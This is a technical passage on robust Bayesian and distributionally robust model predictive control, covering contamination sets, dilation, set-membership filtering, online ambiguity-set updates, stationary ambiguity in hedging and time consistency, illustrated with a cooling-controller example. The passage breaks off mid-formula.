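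This threshold exists only because the formula takes the worst likelihood separately for each cooler. Under the shared sensor fault, a normal reading is always more probable from a healthy cooler, unless the sensor's readings do not depend on the cooler at all. Even with a fault in 37.5 per cent of readings, the first normal reading lowers the upper posterior from 14.5 to 8.8 per cent. If a controller has stopped learning, the engineer should therefore check whether the set includes combinations of likelihoods that no real sensor could produce.

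Applying the formula repeatedly also lets the worst likelihood change from one reading to the next. Suppose η = 0.1 and the sensor gives one normal reading and one alarm. If the sensor's true probabilities are unknown but constant, the upper posterior is 19 per cent. Applying the formula twice gives 23 per cent, because the first update uses a 28 per cent probability that a degraded cooler produces a normal reading, and the second uses 18 per cent. This extra caution might be justified if the sensor drifts, but not if it is stable.

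### Continuous readings and brittleness

For MPC, Caprio, Sale and colleagues suggest contaminated truncated Normal distributions for both the prior and the likelihood. They truncate the Normals because their theorem assumes that every likelihood is bounded. But a Normal density with a fixed standard deviation is already bounded, and truncating it does not bound the contamination, which can be any distribution, including one concentrated in a narrow spike around the thermometer reading. The upper likelihood L̄ is therefore infinite for every θ, and the formula becomes infinity divided by infinity.

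The earlier reading of 9.15 illustrates the effect of narrowing the spike. It implied a disturbance w of 0.15 for a healthy cooler and −0.25 for a degraded one. If w follows a Normal density with standard deviation 0.15, truncated at ±0.3, the reading favours a healthy cooler and lowers the probability of degradation from 10 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Suppose the prior is now contaminated by 0.05 and the likelihood by 0.1, as before, and the likelihood contamination for a degraded cooler is spread evenly over an interval around 9.15. The upper posterior probability of degradation is 15 per cent if the interval is 0.1 wide, 54 per cent if it is 0.01 wide and 92 per cent if it is 0.001 wide, and it approaches 100 per cent as the width shrinks to zero. By the same argument the lower posterior falls to zero, so the reading leaves the controller with a wider range of probabilities for degradation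 than it had before.

Reducing the contamination from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent does not solve the problem, because a spike one hundredth as wide then has almost the same effect.

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan, 2015) shows that this problem is much more general. It treats models as similar if they are close in total variation or share a finite number of moments. When the data are continuous, slightly changing a prior and model can produce almost any posterior conclusion, so two people with arbitrarily similar models can reach opposite conclusions from the same observations, even a large number of them. Bayesian inference is robust if there are only finitely many possible outcomes, which is why the sensor with two readings did not have this problem.

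The worst case is contrived because it requires a sensor error concentrated exactly where the reading fell, and an engineer who chose one contaminating distribution in advance would almost never choose that one. But the set contains such a distribution for every possible reading, so the upper posterior is always computed from the one that matches the actual reading.

An engineer can exclude spikes by capping the contaminating density. With a cap of 2.5 per degree, the upper posterior in this example is 8.9 per cent. Grouping the readings into coarse bins has a similar effect, because contamination of 10 per cent can then add at most 0.1 to the probability of a bin. A high-resolution digital thermometer also gives discrete readings, but its bins are so narrow that the problem remains. The result depends heavily on the cap or the bin width, so choosing either one is a safety assumption.

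### Dilation

In the table above, when η is 0.4, the probability of degradation initially ranges from 9.5 to 14.5 per cent. After a normal reading it ranges from 1.4 to 15.5 per cent, so even a normal reading raises the upper probability. After an alarm it ranges from 8.8 to 55 per cent. Both ranges contain the original one, so it is predictable before the reading that uncertainty will grow. This is called dilation.

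It can even turn a precise probability into a vague one. Suppose a valve is open with probability 0.5, and a sensor reports its position correctly with an unknown probability q between 0.1 and 0.9. If the sensor reports "open", then

P(open | "open") = 0.5q/[0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)] = q

If the sensor reports "closed", the probability that the valve is open is 1 − q. The probability was 0.5 before the reading, but after either reading it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. A controller that requires this probability to be at least 0.4 would therefore accept a plan before the reading and reject it after either one.

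With a single prior and likelihood, this cannot happen. The posterior probabilities, weighted by how often each reading occurs, must average to the prior, so if one reading makes an open valve more probable, the other makes it less probable. This holds for each value of q in the example, but the highest posterior after "open" comes from q = 0.9 and the highest after "closed" from q = 0.1.

The range is wide because the engineer doesn't know whether to trust the sensor or reverse its readings. A sensor that is wrong 90 per cent of the time would be very informative to someone who knew this, since they could reverse what it reports. More readings of the same kind widen the range further. After three "open" readings with independent errors and the same q, it runs from 0.001 to 0.999. Testing the sensor on a valve whose position is known would help. If the test shows that q is at least 0.6, a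 single "open" reading gives a range from 0.6 to 0.9, and a single "closed" reading gives a range from 0.1 to 0.4.

The unknown quantity can also be how two events are related. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, give the example of two tosses of a fair coin that may depend on each other in an unknown way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is one half. After the first toss, whatever its result, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1. A measurement can thus be certain to widen a controller's range of probabilities. Caprio and Seidenfeld also prove that if an experiment has finitely many possible results, updating by Bayes' rule cannot be certain to narrow the range to a part of the old one.

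Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare Bayes' rule for sets with two alternatives. Dempster's rule divides the highest probability of the event and the data together by the highest probability of the data, even if these come from different members of the set. The geometric rule does the same with the lowest probabilities. Their comparison includes a well-known puzzle in which one of three prisoners, chosen at random, will be spared. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. If A is to be spared, the guard can name either, and nobody knows which he would prefer.

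Before the guard answers, A's chance of survival is one third. Applying Bayes' rule for every possible preference of the guard gives a range from zero to one half, whichever name he says. Dempster's rule gives one half for either name, and the geometric rule gives zero. Neither alternative dilates, but both are incoherent, because A's chance cannot rise under both answers or fall under both. Someone who used either rule would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, so changing the rule is a poor way to avoid dilation.

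Gong and Meng show that if the engineer accepts every prior from 0 to 1, Bayes' rule for sets cannot narrow the range, however strong the data. A prior of exactly 0 or 1 never changes, and for any finite amount of evidence, some priors are close enough to 0 or 1 to outweigh it. The controller can therefore learn about probabilities only if the engineer rules out some priors at the start.

### Set-membership filtering

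A controller with hard limits can avoid these difficulties if it needs only the set of possible states. Set-membership filtering keeps all states that are consistent with the dynamics, the measurements and known bounds on the errors.

Suppose the temperature is between 9.3 and 9.7, the cooler is healthy and the controller applies u = 3. The next temperature must then lie between 8.0 and 9.0. If the thermometer reads 8.9 with an error of at most 0.2, this next temperature must also lie between 8.7 and 9.1. Only values from 8.7 to 9.0 meet both conditions, so they form the new set.

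The same procedure works for θ. If the thermometer is exact, x = 8 and u = 1, then a reading of 8.9 rules out the degraded cooler, which would have produced at least 9.1, but a reading of 9.15 leaves both coolers possible.

Engineers usually describe set-membership filtering without probability, but Benavoli and Piga (2015) show in *A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering* that it is a special case of Bayesian updating with sets of distributions. Knowing only that a state lies in a set X means accepting every probability distribution on X. Applying the dynamics and Bayes' rule to each of these distributions gives every distribution on the updated set of possible states. The highest expected value of any quantity comes from a distribution that puts all its probability on a single state, so the filter only needs to track which states are possible. A filter that uses only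 the uniform distribution on X assumes something the engineer doesn't know.

Seen this way, set-membership filtering accepts the vague probabilities that contamination and dilation produce. As long as a reading leaves both coolers possible, the upper probability of each is 100 per cent. The controller learns only when a reading rules something out. Knowing what remains possible is enough to enforce a hard limit but not a chance constraint. The method also depends completely on the assumed bounds. If a disturbance exceeds them, the filter may discard the true state and keep only wrong ones.

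The exact set can also become very complicated. Even for a linear system, the number of corners of the polytope describing it can grow exponentially with time. For polynomial dynamics and bounds, Benavoli and Piga compute a simpler polytope that is guaranteed to contain the exact set, and demonstrate the method on a predator-prey model. Their interpretation would also let one filter combine both kinds of information, such as a bounded disturbance and a Gaussian measurement error.

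### Drawing the set around a robust posterior

DRO-RoBAS, the method of Dellaporta and colleagues, centres its ambiguity set on an estimate that tolerates outliers. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses the probability of the data under each θ, so one outlier that is almost impossible under the model can dominate the result. DRO-RoBAS instead represents uncertainty about the distribution that generated the data and finds the θ whose predictions are closest to that distribution. It measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many smooth functions under the two distributions. One outlier among 100 data points can shift each of these averages only slightly, however extreme it is.

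The ambiguity set contains all distributions within a chosen discrepancy of the robust prediction. The engineer does not have to list alternative likelihoods, but the method assumes that the data are independent draws from one distribution, and a controller's readings are not.

### Updating a few members and an insulin controller

Caprio, Dutta and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to sets of priors and likelihoods for neural networks, in a procedure they call credal Bayesian deep learning. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The engineer chooses a few priors for these weights and a few likelihoods, each corresponding to a different network architecture. The procedure then computes an approximate posterior for every pair of prior and likelihood, so three priors and four likelihoods require 12 posteriors. Caprio, Dutta and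 colleagues think two to five of each is usually enough.

Each posterior gives its own prediction. The procedure keeps these predictions separate and, for each one, finds the smallest region that contains 90 per cent of the probability. The union of these regions has at least 90 per cent probability under every prediction and every mixture of them.

Caprio, Sale and colleagues hope to use the formula for upper posteriors to avoid computing the posterior for every pair of prior and likelihood. In an appendix, however, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues call the formula "inadequate" for their procedure, because using it would require checking its assumptions and computing integrals over all the network's weights.

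Updating only a few members of the set can miss important cases. Suppose a degraded cooler produces a normal sensor reading 10 per cent of the time under one candidate model and 90 per cent under another, while a healthy cooler produces one half the time under both. After one normal reading and one alarm, a prior of 10 per cent for degradation falls to 3.8 per cent under either model, so every mixture of the two posteriors also gives 3.8 per cent. But if the sensor switches between the two behaviours with equal probability at each reading, it gives a normal reading half the time whether or not the cooler is degraded, and the probability of degradation stays at 10 per cent. A controller that had updated only the two original models would wrongly ignore degradation.

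Caprio, Dutta and colleagues tested their procedure in a model predictive controller for an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood glucose and sets insulin doses. Glucose below 70 mg/dl or above 300 mg/dl counted as unsafe. Every five minutes, the networks predicted a range for future glucose levels from recent glucose and insulin values. The controller then chose doses that kept the mean prediction near 120 mg/dl and both ends of the range away from the unsafe levels, while using little insulin.

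The patients were simulated. The networks learned from 28,400 samples without meals, but during the tests the patients ate meals that were not reported to the controller. The table shows how much less time patients spent at unsafe levels with the credal controller than with a controller that averaged its networks into a single Normal prediction.

| What differed between the networks | 90% region | 95% region | 99% region |
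|---|---|---|---|
| Priors, with one architecture | 2.3% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Architectures, with one prior | 0.5% | −3.8% | 4.4% |

These gains are small. If patients spent 10 per cent of their time at unsafe levels with the averaging controller, the largest improvement in the table would reduce this to about 9.5 per cent. Using the set of likelihoods, which the different architectures represent, gave mixed results and made the controller worse in one of the three cases. The controller also only penalised unsafe glucose levels in its objective, so it did not guarantee that glucose would stay within the safe range.

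A second test, of prediction without control, showed a larger difference. The networks predicted the paths of simulated racing cars, and the whole path was meant to stay inside the predicted region 90 per cent of the time. It did so 91 per cent of the time with the credal procedure and 64 per cent with the averaged networks. Part of this improvement may simply come from wider regions, since a union of regions is usually wider than the region of an average. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues attribute the better safety of their insulin controller to the extra caution that wider regions bring.

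In the insulin test, all the Bayesian updating took place before the controller started. The unannounced meals changed the glucose readings, which the controller took into account when it replanned, but its set of posteriors stayed the same.

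## Updating the set while the controller runs

When a controller updates its set while running, each update changes the constraints of the next planning problem, and the controller's inputs determine which data it receives.

### One cycle of Bayesian risk-averse MPC

Li and colleagues represent the posterior for θ with a particle filter, a large collection of candidate values called particles. Their algorithm starts with particles spread uniformly over the parameter range and then repeats these steps:

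1. Measure the new state.
2. Move every particle by a small random amount and weight it by the likelihood it gives to the new state.
3. Draw a fresh collection of particles in proportion to these weights.
4. Find an interval that contains a stated share of the particles, such as 90 per cent.
5. Adopt this credible interval as the ambiguity set if it lies inside the previous set. Otherwise, keep the previous set.
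6. Shift the last plan by one step and improve it for a few iterations, to lower the expected cost under the worst θ in the set.
7. Apply the first input.

The expected cost averages over the disturbance w, so the controller takes the worst case only over θ.

Suppose the cooling controller starts with a uniform prior on θ from 0.6 to 1, and that w is uniform. At x = 9.5 it applies u = 3 and then measures 8.9. Only values of θ between 0.767 and 0.967 could have produced this reading, so about half the particles receive zero weight. The central 90 per cent of the remaining particles lie between 0.777 and 0.957. The controller now needs u = 1.55 to stay within the limit for every θ in this interval and every w, whereas the original set would have required u = 2.

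The credible interval leaves out some values that are still possible. If θ is really 0.77, the temperature can reach 10.01. Set-membership filtering would keep the whole range from 0.767 to 0.967 and avoid this small violation.

Under step 5, the set can only shrink. This helps the planner, because a plan's worst-case cost over a smaller set is never higher than over the larger one, so the shifted plan remains a good starting point. But once the set excludes the true θ, it can never include it again. Suppose the true θ is 0.8 and the set runs from 0.78 to 0.92. After some unlucky readings, the credible interval runs from 0.81 to 0.90, and the controller adopts it as the new set. More data then move the interval to between 0.79 and 0.81, which contains θ, but the controller rejects it because it isn't inside the set.

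### When the posterior finds the true parameter

Li and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to the true parameter with probability one under two conditions. The prior must give the true value a positive probability, and the states and inputs that the system keeps returning to must together distinguish all candidate values. The theorem allows countably many candidates, but not a continuous range.

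The proof uses the logarithm of the posterior probability of the true parameter, which rises on average at each step by the relative entropy between the true distribution of the next state and the controller's averaged prediction. A probability cannot exceed one, so the expected total of these relative entropies is at most −log π₀, where π₀ is the prior probability of the true parameter. With a prior of 50 per cent, this bound is 0.69 however long the system runs. The averaged prediction must therefore become accurate for the inputs that the controller uses.

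Accurate predictions don't always identify the parameter. Li and colleagues call a group of parameter values a blind zone if the data at a given state and input cannot distinguish them. In the simplest case, all the values in the group predict the same distribution. A blind zone also arises if the prediction for one value equals a mixture of the predictions for others.

Suppose the heat the machine adds is uncertain as well. The cooler might be healthy with the machine adding 2 units of heat per step, or degraded with the machine adding 1.2 units. In both cases, the temperature stays constant on average at u = 2, so a controller that holds the machine steady at this effort can never distinguish them. If the workload later adds one more unit of heat per step, a controller that assumes a healthy cooler will apply u = 3. If the cooler is degraded, the temperature will then rise by 0.4 per step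 on average.

With u = 0, the two possibilities predict rises of 2 and 1.2 units, so occasionally switching the cooler off would distinguish them. But as before, u = 0 can't distinguish possibilities that assume the same heat and differ only in the cooler, so the controller needs data from both inputs. In systems without randomness, control engineers call the corresponding requirement "persistent excitation", meaning the inputs must keep varying enough to determine every unknown parameter.

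### What the guarantees assume

Li and colleagues also prove that the system converges to its target once the posterior has found the true parameter. An attractive feature of this result is that the terminal controller only has to stabilise the true system, not every system in the initial set. But the guarantees rest on strong assumptions:

- The planning problem always has a solution. Li and colleagues assume recursive feasibility and leave a formal treatment of constraints to future work.
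- The true parameter belongs to the model class and lies inside the credible intervals. A 90 per cent interval may well miss it at some point in a long run.
- The particle filter approximates the posterior accurately. How many particles this takes remains open, and the small random movements in step 2 stop the particles from ever settling on a single value if their size stays fixed.
- The controller measures the state exactly and knows the density of w.

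The conditions of the two theorems also conflict if taken literally. The convergence proof for the posterior requires every next state to have a positive probability density, so the disturbance must keep pushing the system away from its target. The stability proof requires the expected cost to be zero when the system starts at the target, which is impossible with such a disturbance. A theorem that guaranteed convergence to a region around the target would avoid the conflict.

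The simulation used a cart with a pole hanging from it. The controller had to swing the pole upright and balance it without knowing the pole's mass or length. The cart weighed 1 kilogram, and the force on it could not exceed 10 newtons. The controller planned five steps ahead, each lasting 0.05 seconds, with 1,000 particles and a 90 per cent credible interval. Li and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 100 steps for each of four controllers.

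The new controller had the lowest cost and the smallest tracking error. Nominal and stochastic MPC had similar average results to each other but varied more between runs, and both broke the limit on the pole's angle more often than the new controller. Tube MPC, which planned for a fixed range of parameters, broke it least often but had the highest cost. It also had clearly the worst estimates of the pole's mass and length, which Li and colleagues attribute to cautious movements that revealed little about the pole.

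The target angle was exactly on the limit, so even a slight overshoot counted as a violation. The violation counts are therefore weak evidence of how the controllers would handle a limit that matters for safety.

### Checking an update before using it

Recursive feasibility normally follows from shifting the old plan by one step. An update can break this argument because a plan that satisfies the old constraints may violate the new ones. Suppose the cooling controller plans for θ between 0.6 and 1, and the worst disturbance takes the temperature to exactly 10. If an update then adds θ = 0.5 to the set, the next planning problem has no solution, because a cooler that weak cannot hold the temperature at 10, as the earlier example showed.

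In *Online Learning Based Risk-Averse Stochastic MPC of Constrained Linear Uncertain Systems*, Ning and You (2020) check each update before using it. Their system is linear with known dynamics, and the disturbance has known bounds but an unknown distribution that may change. At each step, the controller calculates the last disturbance from the measured state and uses it to update a mixture model. The model sorts the disturbances into clusters and chooses the number of clusters from the data. The ambiguity set contains the distributions that match each cluster's share and mean, do not exceed its estimated spread, and stay within the bounds. The controller uses this set to compute new margins for its CVaR constraints and a new terminal set.

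The controller then tests the shifted plan against the new constraints. If the plan satisfies them, the controller adopts the update. Otherwise, it keeps the old constraints, which the shifted plan satisfies for every disturbance within the bounds. The next problem has a solution in both cases because the shifted plan is feasible.

This check protects feasibility but not the stated level of risk. The shifted plan is most likely to fail it when the data show that disturbances are worse than assumed. The controller then keeps using margins that the data suggest are too small.

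In a simulation where the disturbances became much larger than in the historical records, the learning controller broke a state limit in 7.2 per cent of cases over the first nine steps, averaged over 100 runs. The same controller without learning did so in 22.3 per cent, above the permitted 15 per cent. In the run that Ning and You describe in detail, the controller accepted every update, so it never used the fallback.

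The margin in that run rose from 0.016 to 0.10, the largest disturbance the bounds allowed. The learning controller therefore ended up about as cautious as a robust one, and a controller that had used the bounds from the start would have had no violations. Learning helped more clearly in another example, where the disturbances formed several clusters and the detailed set lowered the average cost by 9.8 per cent compared with a set based only on the overall mean and covariance.

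### Putting the learner inside the plan

If the controller can predict how its set will change, it can account for the change in its plan. *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control of Markovian Switching Systems* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2020) does this for Markov jump systems, whose dynamics switch at random between a finite number of modes. The controller can see the current mode but doesn't know the probabilities of moving between modes.

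The set is a ball around the observed transition frequencies, much like the total variation ball described earlier. With m observed transitions out of the current mode and a miss probability β, the radius is roughly proportional to √(log(1/β)/m).

When planning, the controller treats these counts as part of the system's state. Each possible sequence of future modes determines the counts, so the controller can compute in advance the ambiguity set it will have at every later point of every branch. Schuurmans and Patrinos prove that the controller is recursively feasible if, from any combination of state, mode and counts in the terminal set, some permitted input keeps the system in that set whichever mode comes next.

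The stability proof also requires the sum of β over all time steps to be finite. With β = 0.05 at every step, the expected number of steps at which the set misses the true distribution could grow without limit. With β = 0.05/(1 + t)² at step t, the sum is about 0.08, so the probability that the set ever misses is at most about 8 per cent.

However, β must not fall too quickly. Schuurmans and Patrinos also allow exponential decay, such as β = 0.05e^(−t), but then log(1/β) grows in proportion to time, as m does, so the radius in this formula never shrinks to zero and the controller remains conservative. With the slower decay, the radius shrinks to zero if every mode keeps recurring. In their longer treatment of these systems, they assume this recurrence and prove, under further conditions, that the optimal cost falls towards the cost with known probabilities.

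Bielecki and colleagues take a similar approach in adaptive robust control, which they developed for problems such as choosing investments. Their state includes a running estimate of θ, and a known rule turns this estimate into a confidence region. At each step, the policy guards against the worst θ in the current region, which may change from step to step. Ordinary robust control keeps the original region throughout, while the usual adaptive control treats the latest estimate as exact.

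They also argue that Bayesian control involves no real learning, because rewriting the problem in terms of a posterior adds no information to the original observations. This is a narrow use of the word "learning". A Bayesian policy reacts to data, and so can a robust policy that never updates its set. The earlier plan did this when it chose its second input after a reading had shown the cooler's condition.

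| Method | What it learns | What keeps the next problem feasible | Do the inputs affect what it learns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Parameters of the dynamics | Assumed | Yes |
| Ning and You | Distribution of the disturbance | A check on the shifted plan | No |
| Schuurmans and Patrinos | Transition probabilities | Counts inside the plan and an invariant terminal set | No |
| Bielecki and colleagues | Distribution of the noise | No state limits to satisfy | No |

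Three of the methods rely on data that arrive whatever the controller does, so they would not help with a cooler whose condition the controller can discover only by using it.

### Caution can help or hinder learning

The predictions for a healthy and a degraded cooler differ by 0.4u. If w is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, the probability that a single reading shows whether the cooler is degraded is u/1.5 for u up to 1.5, and 1 for larger u. The table also shows the highest temperature that could follow if the cooler is degraded.

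| Cooling u | Difference between predictions | Chance that one reading settles it | Highest next x from 9.5 | Highest next x from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.80 | 10.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 50% | 11.35 | 9.85 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 100% | 10.90 | 9.40 |
| 1.8 | 0.72 | 100% | 10.72 | 9.22 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 100% | 10.00 | 8.50 |

Testing with an effort of 1.8 is safe at 8 but unsafe at 9.5. A controller that cools as little as it safely can will apply only 0.5 at 8, which settles the question a third of the time. Applying one more unit of effort would settle it for certain, but the controller's objective doesn't reward doing so.

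At 9.5, the robust input of 3 is the only safe one in the table, and it also identifies the cooler. With the pole, by contrast, the cautious controller learned least. Cautious inputs are informative only when staying safe requires strong action rather than holding back.

Caution can also keep the controller from gathering the data that would let it be less cautious. Suppose the engineer has only tested the cooler up to u = 1 and allows for the possibility that it never removes more than 1 unit of heat per step. The operator must then keep the machine's heat below 0.7 units to leave room for the disturbance. At that level the controller never needs u above 1, so it collects no data there. A single step at u = 3 would show whether the cooler can remove more heat, and it would be harmless because extra cooling cannot overheat the machine.

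In dual control, the controller deliberately chooses informative inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not do this. Their proof relies on the assumption that the inputs will distinguish the parameters, although the controller chooses those inputs. They suggest using the current blind zones to decide what to explore, and leave the design of such a controller to future work.

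### When the plant can change

Earlier learning about the plant becomes less useful if the plant changes. If the set of models can only shrink, a model with a degraded cooler can never return after being ruled out, even if the cooler later fails.

An ordinary Bayesian posterior can recover, but slowly. Suppose the cooling controller uses a Normal density with standard deviation 0.15 for w and has taken 100 readings at u = 2 from a healthy cooler, with w = 0. Each reading multiplies the odds in favour of "healthy" by about 1.5 million. If the cooler then degrades while the temperature is 9.5, and the controller keeps planning for a healthy one, it will take nearly 40 readings to bring the odds back to even. The temperature will have settled at about 11 well before then.

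Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, trace this problem to the assumption that the unknown parameter is fixed. They study neural-network policies trained in a simulator, mainly for hedging, which means trading a share to offset the risk of a financial contract. A common way to make such a policy robust is to draw the simulator's parameter at random at the start of each simulated run and hide it from the policy. The policy must at first choose actions that work for many parameter values, but it can infer the value as it observes the run.

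Mueller and colleagues measure ambiguity by the variance of the parameter given the observations so far. If the parameter is fixed, new observations cannot increase this variance on average, and it falls to zero if different parameter values produce different data. The policy therefore learns to specialise and loses its robustness as the ambiguity disappears.

Their remedy is to let the hidden parameter change during a run. In the version they test most, it has a 1 per cent chance of being redrawn at each step. Old observations gradually become less relevant, so uncertainty about the parameter never disappears. They call ambiguity stationary if the policy's probability distribution over the parameter varies with events but does not drift systematically during the run. In practice, they have the policy collect observations for a while before it acts, so that the ambiguity can settle at its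 long-run level.

If the cooling controller's model included a 1 per cent chance at each step that someone replaces the cooler with one equally likely to be healthy or degraded, its probability of a degraded cooler would never fall below 0.5 per cent before a new reading. After the failure at 9.5, a single reading would raise that probability above 99 per cent, but the reading would already be 10.42. To prevent this first overshoot, the controller would have to guard against a degraded cooler even when its probability is only 0.5 per cent.

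If either cooler could be present at the next step, a controller enforcing a hard limit would always have to plan for both, and learning would not help. Learning can help if the engineer knows that the cooler deteriorates gradually. For example, if θ falls by at most 0.01 per step, a recent measurement still puts a lower bound on the current θ.

### Tests on hedging

Mueller and colleagues compared policies trained with fixed parameters and policies trained with changing ones. In one test, a contract's value depended on how far a share price moved in either direction over 64 trading days, and the share's volatility was unknown. Each policy first observed 64 days at one volatility and then traded at another.

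The policy trained with a fixed parameter did well when the volatility stayed about the same and badly when it changed, especially when it rose from low to high. Training with changing parameters lowered the risk score from 16.42 to 14.94 in the case where it helped most, and raised it from 5.42 to 5.93 in the case where it hurt most. Analysis of the networks' internal states suggested that the fixed-parameter policy did worse after a jump in volatility because its estimate of the volatility was less accurate and more confident.

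Average performance barely showed this weakness. On simulated runs with occasional changes, the risk scores were nearly equal, at 10.19 and 10.15, because about half of the runs had no change and many changes were small. Tests of an adaptive controller should therefore deliberately include abrupt changes.

Worst-case training does not always solve the problem. In a simple investment example, a policy that minimised its worst loss over a range of average returns never invested if that range included zero. A policy that minimised its worst regret, the shortfall compared with someone who knows the true average return, was less cautious. However, it specialised over time and reacted slowly when the return changed.

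A test on real prices used shares in the S&P 100 index, with the range of volatilities fitted to data from 2006 to 2015 and the policies tested on data from 2016 to 2025. Training with changing parameters gave the lowest risk for six of ten contracts. For the other four, all the methods performed similarly, with the fixed-parameter policy slightly ahead. In the 10% of periods with the largest swings in volatility, training with changing parameters again did best overall, while for five of the ten contracts the fixed-parameter policy did worse than a simple rule based on recent volatility.

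The researchers trained each policy only once. They note that retraining the fixed-parameter policy at every step, as an MPC controller effectively does when it replans, might narrow the gap.

The principle applies best when the controller cannot influence the uncertain process, as when a trader's hedge neither changes a share's volatility nor reveals more about it. But a cooling controller's effort affects how much its next reading reveals, so its uncertainty depends on its actions. Mueller and colleagues say that stationary ambiguity is the wrong assumption for a robot exploring a new room, because its uncertainty should fall as it explores. A cooler is an intermediate case, because the controller can test it, but the cooler may still fail later.

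### Cancelling the error without finding its cause

L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao developed in the 2000s, handles a changing plant without identifying its parameters. A fast estimator treats the whole gap between the predicted and measured states as one unknown disturbance. A low-pass filter removes the rapid part of the disturbance estimate, and the controller uses the rest to cancel the disturbance. Under assumed bounds on the model error and how fast it changes, the real state stays within a guaranteed distance of an ideal reference system's state.

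Later work by Hovakimyan and colleagues extends this idea to probability distributions. The adaptive controller keeps the distribution of the real state inside a Wasserstein ball around the distribution that the nominal model predicts. The other methods estimate an ambiguity set and plan for it, whereas this controller acts continuously to keep the set small. A planner could then use the ball's guaranteed radius as its margin.

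Blind zones matter less here because the controller needs only the size of the error, not its cause. But the method cannot cancel an error before it appears in the measurements, and the actuator needs enough spare capacity. If the machine adds 3 units of heat per step and a degraded cooler removes at most 2.4, the temperature will rise even if the controller estimates the 0.6-unit shortfall exactly.

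## Why replanning with a new set can contradict the earlier plan

A controller may reject its earlier plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the plan was to raise the workload if a sensor reports "normal". The sensor does report "normal", but when the controller recomputes the worst case, leaving the workload alone now looks better. A planning method is time consistent if decisions that were optimal in the original plan always remain optimal when the controller replans. Minimising expected cost under one known model is time consistent, but minimising the worst expected cost over a set of models may not be.

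### One unknown parameter, or a new one at each step

*A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives a two-step example. At each step, a system moves up with probability p and otherwise down, and p is either 0.4 or 0.6. One move up and one move down cost 100 in total, while two moves in the same direction cost nothing. The alternative is a fixed cost of 50.

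If p is the same at both steps, the chance of one move in each direction is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent for either value of p. The expected cost of the gamble is 48, so it looks better than paying 50. After the first move, the chance that the second goes the opposite way may be as high as 60 per cent. The worst expected cost is then 60, so paying 50 looks better. This happens whichever direction the first move takes, so the reversal is certain before the first step.

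It happens because the worst p after an upward move is 0.4 and the worst p after a downward move is 0.6. The original plan had to assume the same p in both cases, while replanning takes the worst p for the case that occurred. The worst expected cost depends on how freely nature may choose:

| Nature's choice of p | Worst expected cost |
|---|---|
| One value for both steps | 48 |
| Two values, both fixed in advance | 52 |
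| Two values, the second picked after the first move | 60 |

More freedom for nature never lowers the worst case, and the proof is short. Let Z be the total cost, Y the first observation and 𝒫 the set of models. For any model P in the set, the expected cost is the average, over the possible observations, of the expected cost given each observation:

E_P[Z] = E_P[E_P[Z | Y]] ≤ E_P[max over P′ in 𝒫 of E_P′[Z | Y]]

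The inequality holds because the largest value over the set is at least the value under P. Taking the maximum over P on both sides gives

max over P of E_P[Z] ≤ max over P of E_P[max over P′ of E_P′[Z | Y]]

The left side is the single worst case, which is 48 in the example, and the right side is the nested worst case, which is 60. With more steps, the same argument applies at each step.

Xin and Goldberg (2013), in *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints*, call a set rectangular if the two sides are equal for every non-negative cost. For a system with finitely many states, this usually means that any permitted transition probabilities for one state can be combined with any permitted ones for another. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes sets in which the transition probabilities vary independently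 for each state from sets in which they vary independently for each state-action pair. With either kind, an engineer can adapt standard dynamic programming algorithms to find the best robust policy. Without rectangularity, the problem is strongly NP-hard in general, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

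### What rectangularity costs

A cooler does not switch between healthy and degraded at every step, so θ is fixed but unknown, and the resulting set is not rectangular. If the machine has only an upper temperature limit, this makes no difference, because θ = 0.6 is the worst value at every step.

Whether θ is fixed or may change at every step matters if the temperature must also stay above 8. In the earlier example with this band, the controller could apply one safe input at x = 9 and learn from the next reading which cooler the machine has. If θ is fixed, the controller can then hold the temperature between 8 and 10 indefinitely. If θ may change at every step, the reading gives no information about θ at the next step, and above 9.8 no input is safe for both coolers. At x = 10, for example, a degraded cooler needs at least 3.83 units of effort to stay below 10, but a healthy one allows at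 most 3.7 before the temperature may fall below 8. Starting from 9, no policy can then guarantee more than two steps in the band. The rectangular set makes planning consistent, but it leaves out the engineer's knowledge that a cooler does not switch between healthy and degraded at every step.

Xin and Goldberg show that sensible hedging can produce an inconsistent plan. In their example, a shop starts with ten items. Demand in the first period is 1 or 3 with equal probability, which leaves nine or seven items. Demand in the second period has mean 8 and standard deviation 2, but its distribution is otherwise unknown. Every item left over or missing at the end costs 1, and new orders are free.

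The best initial plan is to order nothing at either stock level. One level is above the mean and the other below it, so a distribution that is worst for one is not worst for the other, and the expected cost in the second period is at most 2. But once the stock has fallen to seven, the other level no longer matters. The worst expected cost is then 2.24 with seven items and 2 with eight, so a shop that recalculates will order one more.

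A non-rectangular set does not always cause a conflict. Xin and Goldberg prove that some optimal plan remains optimal after replanning if the ideal stock level never falls from one period to the next and the initial stock is not above it. They also give an example in which every optimal plan remains optimal even though the nested worst case is higher than the single worst case.

### Compounding risk at every step

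Chow and Pavone avoid the inconsistency by nesting the risk measure in the same way. With stage costs Z₀, Z₁ and so on, their controller minimises

Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + …))

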